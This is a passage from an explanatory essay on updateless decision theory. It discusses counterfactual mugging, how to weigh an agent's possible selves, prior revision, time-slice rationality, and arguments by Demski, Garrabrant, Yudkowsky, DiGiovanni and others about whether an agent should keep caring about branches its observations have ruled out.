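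Neither self can settle this by consulting its own preferences. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number leaves the preferences it represents unchanged, so doubling the value of every hike does not change what the hiker would choose for itself, but it does change V. We could ignore this difficulty in the earlier problems because the heads-self and the tails-self valued a dollar equally. Demski and colleagues compare updateless decision theory to a utilitarian who maximises the total welfare of the agent's possible selves. An agent that learns its values also faces the utilitarian's problem of comparing the welfare of people who want different things.

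The same problem affects Demski's machine that has to learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows. In the version with nosy neighbours, always making rainbows is worth 100 and always making puppies is worth 90. If we double every utility under the puppy hypothesis, always making puppies is worth 180, so the machine makes only puppies, even for people who turn out to value rainbows. The bargaining rule that Demski proposed avoids this problem because rescaling one party's gains doesn't change which policy it selects, though the parties still need an agreed fallback.

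The agent could also let its earliest self set the scale, perhaps according to how that self wanted its values to develop. All the selves would share one objective again. But the hiker might have to act on an exchange rate it finds absurd, and it would then face Dai's choice between the values it has now and the values it started with.

### Selves that have calculated different amounts

Even if the selves have the same values, they may not have the same prior. Suppose Omega runs counterfactual mugging with a distant binary digit of π in place of a coin. If the digit is 1, Omega asks for the $100. If it is 0, Omega gives the agent $10,000 provided the agent would have paid had the digit been 1. A self with no time to calculate gives each value probability 1/2, so it pays. A self with enough time works out that the digit is 1. Paying is worthwhile for this self only if it still gives 0 a probability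 above 1/101, and it has a proof that the digit isn't 0.

The second self has observed only the results of its own thinking. If the agent treats a calculation as part of its prior, it can stop caring about the other branch without ever conditioning on an observation. To keep paying, it must also be updateless about arithmetic and give weight to a case it knows is contradictory.

Nesov's warning about instances with unequal computing power applies here. Suppose Omega runs the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma on a digit of π, and the agent has a supercomputer if the digit is 1 but only a minute to think if it is 0. The self with only a minute pays because it can't rule out either value, while the self with the supercomputer calculates the digit and refuses. With the original weights of one half each, V falls from $9,900 to $4,950, even though neither self is selfish or has updated on anything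 it saw.

The self with the supercomputer could choose the policy that seems best given what the hurried self knows. The two selves would then share a prior again, provided the hurried self can find the same policy in a minute. But the self with the supercomputer would have to ignore its own calculation when choosing the policy.

A commenter on *In defense of open-minded UDT* describes another way an earlier and a later self can disagree, even when both judge by the earlier self's prior. Suppose a person is deciding whether to program an early AI system to take some action in a thousand years, when the system will be a superintelligence and could make the decision itself. The person's decision is probably correlated mostly with those of other humans and other evolved species, and the superintelligence's mostly with those of other superintelligences. If both treat their choices as evidence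 of what correlated agents choose, they may value the same action differently under the same prior. The person would then have reason not to leave the decision to the superintelligence.

Demski replied that one could rule this out by assuming that the world responds only to an agent's policy, not to how or when the agent arrives at it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues make an assumption of this kind. They show that an agent using UDT1.1 then never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it can choose the same outward behaviour without the modification and get the same result.

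They aren't satisfied with this theorem because one calculation chooses the whole policy, so no self ever has to trust another. A powerful agent can't realistically work out every response in advance, so they want results in which earlier selves can't predict exactly what later ones will do. For UDT1.0, which chooses one action at a time, they add the assumption that any policy at least as good overall also looks at least as good at each observation. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it amounts to the agent believing that its own decisions are good. Both theorems also assume that all the selves share one prior and one utility function.

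### Revising the prior

Selves may also disagree because one has thought of a possibility the other has missed. An agent that has never thought of No-mega, the predictor that rewards people who would have refused Omega, expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. Suppose No-mega occurs to it only when Omega asks for the money, and it then gives No-mega a prior probability of 40 percent. Paying is now worth $2,970 and refusing $4,000. The agent refuses, even though its earlier self wanted it to pay and it has not updated on how the coin landed.

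*Open-minded updatelessness*, proposed in 2023, permits such changes. One of its originators explains in a comment on *In defense of open-minded UDT* that the agent would revise its prior when it became aware of new possibilities or reflected on the principles by which anyone should set a prior. Seeing a coin land involves neither, so an open-minded agent that already knew about every relevant predictor would keep heads at 1/2 after seeing tails, and pay. It gives up coordination only between selves that have different ideas about what is possible or how to weigh the possibilities.

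In his 2024 defence, Demski went further and questioned whether an agent should remain updateless about ordinary observations forever. He imagines that Omega comes back every week, refers to the same coin toss and asks for another $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. Paying is the better policy under the prior every week, so an updateless agent never stops. By the hundredth week it has paid $10,000, and Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then. Several readers said they would keep paying, and he later agreed that the example mostly persuades those who already share his intuition.

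He considers his other example stronger. An agent's prior gives a probability of 1/2 to Earth and 1/2 to a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to decide as an updating agent would. An updating agent would refuse to pay Omega, so if the reward is worth more than $4,950, an updateless agent on Earth refuses too. If the prior gave the lizards' world only a one-in-a-million chance, a reward of about $5 billion would have the same effect. The agent refuses even though it can see that it is on Earth, because it judges its policy by the prior. If the lizards had rewarded a different policy, it might have adopted that one.

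An agent needs a broad prior to learn about an unfamiliar world, and a broad prior will contain many strange possibilities. One reader objected that worlds that reward a policy might be balanced by others that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem, but still thought that an updateless agent with a broad prior would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by what it knew about its own. Another reader noted that an ordinary Bayesian might give up apples for life because it believed in a god who rewards this after death. Demski answered that updateless agents have that problem too, in addition to the influence of imaginary worlds.

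Demski therefore explores a condition called Eventual Learning. At time t, the agent chooses the policy that is best according to the beliefs it held at an earlier time f(t). This earlier time can lag far behind t, but it must grow without bound, so the agent eventually takes every observation into account. He uses the condition to show how easily an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't insist that rational agents must satisfy it.

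A simple version would use beliefs that are a year out of date. If Omega asks for money every week, this agent pays for 52 weeks and then stops, because its year-old beliefs now include the result of the coin toss. It loses $5,200 if the coin landed tails and receives $520,000 if it landed heads, so its expected gain under the original prior is $257,400. An agent that updated at once would have gained nothing. But the agent forgoes another $4,950 in expected gain, under the same prior, for each week after it stops. Its selves within the first year share an objective, and later selves have a different one.

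The self before the toss would want to prevent this, so the agent is dynamically inconsistent again. Demski has an imaginary critic raise this objection and add that an agent can't do better than to trust its own prior. He replies that it can, because Alice may defer to Bob's opinion without knowing what it is if she thinks he is better informed, and she may defer to her own future opinions in the same way. This is a good reason for an agent to want to learn, but it doesn't show which of the things it learns should change its prior. For example, before the toss the agent expects its later belief about the coin to be more accurate, yet it still wants the tails-self to pay.

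Occasional revision may do little harm in more ordinary settings. *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2012) considers a decision-maker who normally updates by Bayes' rule but forms a new model when the old one fails a statistical test. If this happens rarely, he is approximately consistent over time and vulnerable only to "small" Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss). But an updateless agent that revises even once at the wrong moment may lose whatever Omega was offering.

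### Updating on one thing and not another

An agent that revises its prior for some reasons and not for others is only partly updateless. Suppose it sees the results of two fair coin flips and updates on the first but not the second. It has four possible selves, one for each pair of results. The two that saw the first coin land heads both give probability 1/2 to each result of the second coin, so they share an objective. The two that saw the first coin land tails share another. V is the average of these two objectives.

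Now suppose Omega asks for $100 if both coins land tails, and pays $10,000 in one other branch if it predicts that the agent would have agreed to pay the $100.

| Branch where Omega pays | Partly updateless agent | Fully updateless agent |
|---|---|---|
| **First coin tails, second coin heads** | Pays | Pays |
| **First coin heads, second coin tails** | Refuses | Pays |
| **Both coins heads** | Refuses | Pays |

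Under the full prior, agreeing is worth $2,475 in every row, but the partly updateless self cares about the $10,000 only if it goes to a member of its own group. Selves in the same group play a common-interest game and may need to choose their policies together, as UDT1.1 does. Selves in different groups have all the conflicts that updated selves have. For example, if Omega ran the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma on the first coin, each group would refuse to pay for the other's benefit.

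Agents can't always be ranked by how updateless they are. An agent that updates only on the first coin and one that updates only on the second will coordinate different pairs of selves, and neither can coordinate every pair the other can. A reader of *In defense of open-minded UDT* suggested that real agents would end up with many local commitments, because more distant versions of oneself are harder to coordinate with. Those local groups of selves would then have to coordinate with one another.

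Another reader doubted that an agent could use any general rule to decide which updates are safe. An agent that updates on mathematics but not on coins will refuse to pay when Omega uses a digit of π instead of a coin. If the agent updates only on which beliefs it endorses after reflection, Omega can make its offer depend on which beliefs those are. Demski was willing to assume such cases away to get clean results, and suggested that an agent facing the same offer many times could accept it sometimes and refuse it other times. The reader replied that the agent still has to either accept or refuse each time.

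## Whether an agent should keep caring about branches it has ruled out

The algebra shows what follows from updating and from not updating, but not which an agent should do. People who argue about which is right often already disagree about what updating changes.

### A change of belief or a change of values

As shown earlier, an updated self chooses as it would if it kept the prior but didn't value the branches it has excluded. Two explanations therefore fit the tails-self's refusal to pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. It may be certain of tails and value money in any branch, which makes paying worth −$100. Or it may still give heads a probability of 1/2 but not value money in the heads branch, which makes paying worth −$50.

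We can't distinguish these two selves by their bets either. A ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads pays out only in the heads branch, so it is worth nothing to a self that is certain of tails or to one that doesn't care what happens on heads. Both would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $1 on tails.

A LessWrong contributor who proposed "pseudo-Bayesian decision theory" prefers to describe updating in terms of value. On this reading, an agent that updates still considers worlds where it doesn't exist as a conscious observer possible, but doesn't care what happens in them. If the agent's choices affect whether it exists, it is hard to say where to set zero on the value scale, as it was in transparent Newcomb.

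If updating is a loss of concern, the loss can be partial. Wei Dai, who had found it hard to reconcile full updatelessness with selfishness, suggested that an agent might care less about worlds it has ruled out without being indifferent to them. Or its utility function might combine an updateless concern for others with a concern for itself that changes with what it observes. An agent with this utility function would say "nay" in Psy-Kosh's problem, where all the money goes to charity, but would refuse to pay Omega if it wanted the money for itself.

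Someone who sees a coin land tails has only learned something about the coin, so it may seem odd to say that her values have changed. One participant in these discussions separates beliefs from values by using probabilities to describe the world and utilities to describe the agent. On this view, if new information about the world explains a change in someone's choices, the change belongs in the probabilities, so updating is a change of belief.

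But selves who agree about the facts can still disagree about policies. An updated and an updateless tails-self both know the coin landed tails, and they agree on what each policy yields on heads and on tails, but they choose differently when Omega asks for money. The updateless self still uses the prior probability of heads to compare policies, though no longer as an estimate of how the coin landed. Calling that number a belief or a degree of concern doesn't settle whether the agent should keep using it.

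Another contributor described three ways an updateless agent might be thinking as it hands over the $100. It might regard all the branches as equally real. It might think that only one is actual but care about the others anyway. Or it might care only about the actual branch, and want nothing there except to act rightly, as defined by a fixed formula containing the old probabilities. This last agent doesn't regret losing the $100, because acting rightly is all it wanted. That makes its behaviour understandable, but it doesn't explain why anyone should adopt the formula. The agent's builder has a reason to give it the formula if the builder will receive whatever the agent earns and doesn't yet know how the coin will land.

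### The argument from self-modification

An agent that can foresee the toss is in the same position as the builder. The main argument for keeping the prior's weights starts there:

1. Before the toss, the agent expects to gain $4,950 if its tails-self would pay, and nothing if it would refuse.
2. If the agent foresees that an updated tails-self would refuse, it will bind or rewrite that self, provided that doing so costs less than $4,950.
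3. A way of deciding is defective if an agent that uses it would replace it.
4. An agent avoids this defect only if its later selves keep weighting the branches as it does now.

Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical foundations of agency, concludes that agents that are stable under reflection are updateless. They keep caring about the worlds where their observations would have been different.

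The first two steps hold even for a sophisticated chooser, but for a causal reasoner only if Omega has yet to make its forecast.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has defended the third step most insistently. He holds that dynamic inconsistency is always a fault because it makes an agent unstable under reflection. The economist Robin Hanson thought such cases were ordinary time inconsistency and compared them to revenge. We want to commit to punishing anyone who hurts us, but once the harm is done we would rather save the effort. Yudkowsky replied that an agent able to modify itself would remove that later reluctance.

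Yudkowsky also compared time with space. Nobody would accept arithmetic that gave different answers in Dallas and Minneapolis, and he saw no reason to be more tolerant of disagreement between two times. He also asked whether the parts of a program should start fighting one another if it were spread over a region so large that light took a noticeable time to cross it. The program is the more persuasive example. People in Dallas and Minneapolis may sensibly disagree about whether to carry an umbrella, because they see different skies. The parts of the program also receive different data, but its designer still wants them to serve one purpose. The argument still has to show that an agent's selves should be like those parts.

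A theorem about UDT1.1 by Demski and colleagues gives the last step some support. It shows that one kind of updateless agent is stable, but not that every stable agent must resemble it.

### What expected utility assumes

Garrabrant also thinks expected utility theory may be a mistake because, as far as he knows, every argument for it assumes that an agent stops caring about a possible world once an observation rules it out.

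His example is an argument Yudkowsky has used. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. These preferences violate the *independence axiom*, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Here the third option is getting nothing, and mixing it in with a probability of 1/2 turns the first pair of options into the second.

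Now a fair coin decides whether she gets to play at all. Before the toss, she prefers a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million, so she pays a penny to set a switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands in her favour, she prefers a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to set the switch back. She has paid two pennies to leave the switch where it was, which is supposed to show that her preferences are irrational.

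Garrabrant objects that the agent pays the second penny only because, after seeing the coin, she ranks her options as though she could never have lost the toss. If she kept ranking the whole lottery, she would leave the switch alone and keep the second penny. An updateless agent could therefore rank lotteries in an order that violates independence and choose the policy whose lottery it ranks highest.

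Paying in counterfactual mugging doesn't itself violate independence. It can look like a violation because refusing is better when the tails branch is considered alone, but paying is better once the heads branch is included. Independence applies only when both options are mixed with the same third thing, and here the heads branch contains $10,000 if the agent's policy is to pay and nothing if its policy is to refuse. An agent that pays can still be maximising V.

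If Garrabrant is right, the selves' shared objective need not be V. The proof that no self gains by leaving an optimal policy would still hold, because it needs only a ranking of policies that all the selves accept. But the decomposition of V into branch objectives would no longer apply, because it relies on adding up the values of separate branches.

Vladimir Nesov thinks the two ideas conflict more fundamentally. Arguments for expected utility require an agent's many decisions to cohere with one another. An updateless agent makes only one decision, its choice of policy, so that decision has nothing to cohere with. Nesov still considers some kind of coherence between actions a natural principle, and he thinks it counts against pure updatelessness. In his view, both approaches are incomplete, and neither can be used to refute the other.

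### Time-slice rationality

DiGiovanni bases his case against dynamic consistency on *time-slice rationality*, a view defended by the philosopher Brian Hedden. A person's Monday and Tuesday selves mostly share their values, but they have different evidence, and no point of view is privileged for both. What is rational for the Tuesday self depends on the Monday self only as it might depend on any other agent it may need to coordinate with.

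On this view, a loss spread over several decisions isn't evidence that anyone chose badly. Someone may make one bet on Monday and another on Tuesday that together guarantee a loss. The view treats the person's Monday and Tuesday selves as separate agents, neither of whom entirely controls the loss. Tuesday's self decides only about Tuesday's bet and should choose what looks best then.

DiGiovanni accepts that the earlier self should bind the later one if it can, but denies that forming an intention is enough to do this. An intention no more obliges the later self than publicly endorsing a social norm obliges other people. If the binding does work, we don't need updateless decision theory to explain what the later self does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz similarly says that in such a case your future self would just carry out your plan, and would no longer decide by its own information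 and goals.

DiGiovanni has an answer to the objection that people follow through on intentions all the time. He says that usually they have learned nothing relevant in the meantime, or the circumstances help. Someone who has talked himself into going to the gym would rather exercise than turn round and go home. Someone who promised to keep a secret wants to keep it because of her conscience. But DiGiovanni finds it hard to imagine working himself up to leave money in an open box, then seeing the money and feeling worse about taking it.

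*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* offers another explanation of why people keep to their plans. We care about the kind of story others could tell about our behaviour over time, and our social nature makes this concern inescapable. Someone who always does what is best by her present concerns will then often stick to her earlier plans, although no rule of rationality links her choices at different times. She might even pay Omega if seeing herself as someone who keeps her word is worth more than $100 to her, but she would be paying for a benefit she gets in the actual branch.

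Joe Carlsmith raises a harder question about Parfit's hitchhiker. Stranded in the desert, he would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay the driver, since the driver would then rescue him. Why not skip the bomb and simply pay? In reply, DiGiovanni describes a case where your mother, who values your survival as much as you do, finds you safe in the city with a frail and harmless driver who demands that she burn $5. We wouldn't ask there why she doesn't just burn it.

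The comparison describes how the request looks after the rescue, but the driver in Parfit's story stopped because of what he foresaw. If he had rescued you only because he foresaw that your mother would burn the money, an updateless agent in her place would burn it, for the same reason it would pay in its own case. Someone who finds that absurd will probably find the original payment absurd too.

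DiGiovanni considers the reply that the later self is really choosing a policy, and that paying or leaving the small box is the policy that earns most. He answers that it earns most only when judged by the prior, and that whether to judge by the prior is what the two sides dispute. Yet he agrees that the earlier self may have good reason to make its successor believe in updatelessness. So the two sides can agree about what the agent wants before the toss and what it would do to its later selves. They disagree about the third step, the inference from "I would have made myself pay" to "I ought to pay".

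DiGiovanni adds that people sometimes use the argument where no earlier self could have wished to bind them. For example, nobody existed before knowing whether they would exist. He also worries that people mistake intentions for commitments, and so may give something up to honor a commitment they never made and get nothing in return.

A simpler complaint is that paying on tails helps nobody. The agent knows the heads branch didn't happen, so no actual person receives the $10,000. One critic of Garrabrant added that it seems crazy to base a choice on something the choice can't affect. An updateless agent can grant that nobody actual gains and still pay, because it judges its policy as a whole. The complaint also doesn't apply to every problem of this kind. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, an agent that ignores the other branch ends up poorer whichever way the coin lands.

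### Reasons that don't presuppose the answer

In *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*, Julian Stastny (2023) asks why someone who wasn't born updateless might become so. He defines updatelessness as choosing what you would have wanted to commit to before you learned what you now know. Roughly, this means doing something bad by your current judgment, so he wants reasons for it that don't assume UDT.

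One reason to keep caring about ruled-out branches is an earlier commitment. A resolute agent could commit to acting, in every future problem, as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. If the agent follows some updating theory X when it commits, Stastny calls the result "Son of X". The agent's later behavior depends on what X recommended and what the agent believed when it committed, so two agents that commit at different times may behave differently.

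An agent might instead care about other branches for their own sake, perhaps because it thinks they exist. It might also pay because it suspects it is Omega's simulation. Stastny points out that this suspicion subtly conflicts with the assumption that Omega is honest, since Omega tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails.

The remaining argument for updatelessness is that every alternative fails. Someone might reject causal decision theory because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, then find fault with evidential decision theory, and so on until only an updateless theory is left. Stastny isn't convinced that the verdicts are clear enough for this argument. An agent that already knows Omega's digit of π can say that the world with the prize is impossible, so it wins by refusing. He finds it a stronger reason for updatelessness that updating agents have trouble with evidence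 about their own existence or position, which exposes them to sets of bets that guarantee a loss. A reader objected that these questions can't be avoided, because anyone who forms beliefs about the world needs some view of how likely they were to find themselves in it.

These reasons lead to different kinds of updatelessness. Stastny doubts that commitment, concern for other branches and uncertainty about being simulated would together persuade an agent to ignore a mathematical fact it had known from the start. An agent could come to ignore such a fact by adopting an updateless theory outright. But it would then have to choose a prior and decide which mathematical facts the prior includes, and the theory provides no method for doing so.

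One commenter on Stastny's post suggests how an agent could come to care indirectly about a case it knows is impossible. Suppose one agent knows that the hundredth digit of π is odd, a hypothetical second agent knows that it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first agent has no reason of its own to consider the second, because the second can't exist. But the ignorant agent must take both of them seriously, and the first agent has reason to cooperate with the ignorant one. The first agent therefore gives some weight to the impossible agent for the ignorant agent's sake.

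*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* takes a related approach, treating the awkward cases as involving a separate consideration outside decision theory, something like cooperating with your past self. On this account, people who pay Omega must think they owe their past self something, but they needn't believe that paying is the best choice from their present point of view. Time-slice rationality allows for such cooperation, but DiGiovanni would ask what the past self has done to earn it.

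### Whether the two sides disagree

Paul Christiano thinks much of the dispute about updating is a matter of words. Philosophers who defend causal decision theory and people who design machines are interested in different questions, and they use "right" differently. He expects that causal decision theorists wouldn't recommend building a machine that follows their theory, because doing so would have bad consequences. Most of them would also agree that if they could stop taking the actions they call right, they should.

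Christiano describes an updateless agent as doing something that is bad for it in its present situation and good for it in others. Both sides can accept that description, which leaves the question of whether to call the action right. He thinks communities that seldom talk to each other can get by with different answers.

In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Abram Demski rejects the view that updating and updateless theories don't conflict because updating theories tell an agent which action is best and updateless theories tell it which policy is best. Demski finds a similar view in the philosopher Will MacAskill, who holds that defecting can be the right action even though the right sort of person cooperates.

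Demski first asks what it means to put an agent into a problem. If decision theory is only for giving advice, a problem is an agent's state of mind and a list of actions. If it is for designing agents, a problem is more like a test rig. We insert a way of deciding, and the problem uses it at various points to produce a world. We can then check whether the agent's beliefs fit that world.

Demski's example of a bad fit is the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Causal decision theorists recommend smoking. But an agent that follows their theory, and knows that it does, will smoke whether or not it has the gene, so it can't consistently believe that the statistics linking smoking with the gene apply to it. The problem therefore can't happen to that agent, and Demski doesn't think we should judge the theory by it.

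Demski considers two standards for a good fit. The looser one lets Omega ask what the agent would do on seeing a full box, even if the box is never full. Under this standard, leaving the small box and paying Omega is better if we judge ways of deciding by their average results. The stricter one requires the agent's whole state of mind to be accurate whenever Omega consults it, so an agent that Omega imagines must know that it may be imaginary. An updating agent then has the information it needs to choose well. Demski leans towards the looser standard because it seems to cover more problems, but he accepts that the two may be equally general.

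DiGiovanni would point out that averaging over a whole problem still favours the updateless side from the start, since the average is taken before anyone has seen anything. Demski also admits that an updateless agent needs a prior, which the problem doesn't supply. Evidential decision theory needs only the agent's present state of mind, and causal decision theory needs that plus causal information.

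Demski's other argument relies less on averages. An agent in nature is a collection of parts and decisions that serve connected purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide, its heart pumps its blood, and its organs mostly don't work against each other. Demski concludes that good advice to an agent shouldn't set its decisions against one another. This would give the third step the support it lacks, because an agent that wants to rewrite its later selves is in conflict with them.

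Whether conflict between an agent's updated selves is a reason to stop updating depends on what counts as conflict. Under one test, which Demski suggests tentatively, the selves conflict if some other policy would be better for at least one of the agent's decision points and worse for none. By this test, updated selves conflict in all-upside cases such as the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. They don't conflict in mixed-upside cases such as counterfactual mugging and Psy-Kosh's problem, so the test gives no reason to stop updating in those cases.

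A time-slice theorist can reject even this modest requirement. When two people both defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma, they also miss an outcome that each would prefer, yet many game theorists would call neither of them irrational. If an agent's selves need be no more unified than two people are, they aren't irrational either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows that inconsistent choices may be inevitable for a person so fragmented over time that she has no lasting concerns to which she remains accountable. The dispute therefore depends on whether the selves in different branches share a concern, and on what that concern is.

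Demski allows for both answers. He proposes that an agent's selves might share a question about what matters without sharing beliefs about the answer. If the agent is sure from the beginning what it values and how likely each branch is, it should be fully updateless. But an agent that cares only about what happens in the real world, and treats the result of Omega's coin flip as part of the question of which world that is, may refuse to pay once it has seen tails. Demski doesn't count this refusal as a conflict between the agent's selves. He says he hasn't fully worked out the proposal and isn't certain of the details.
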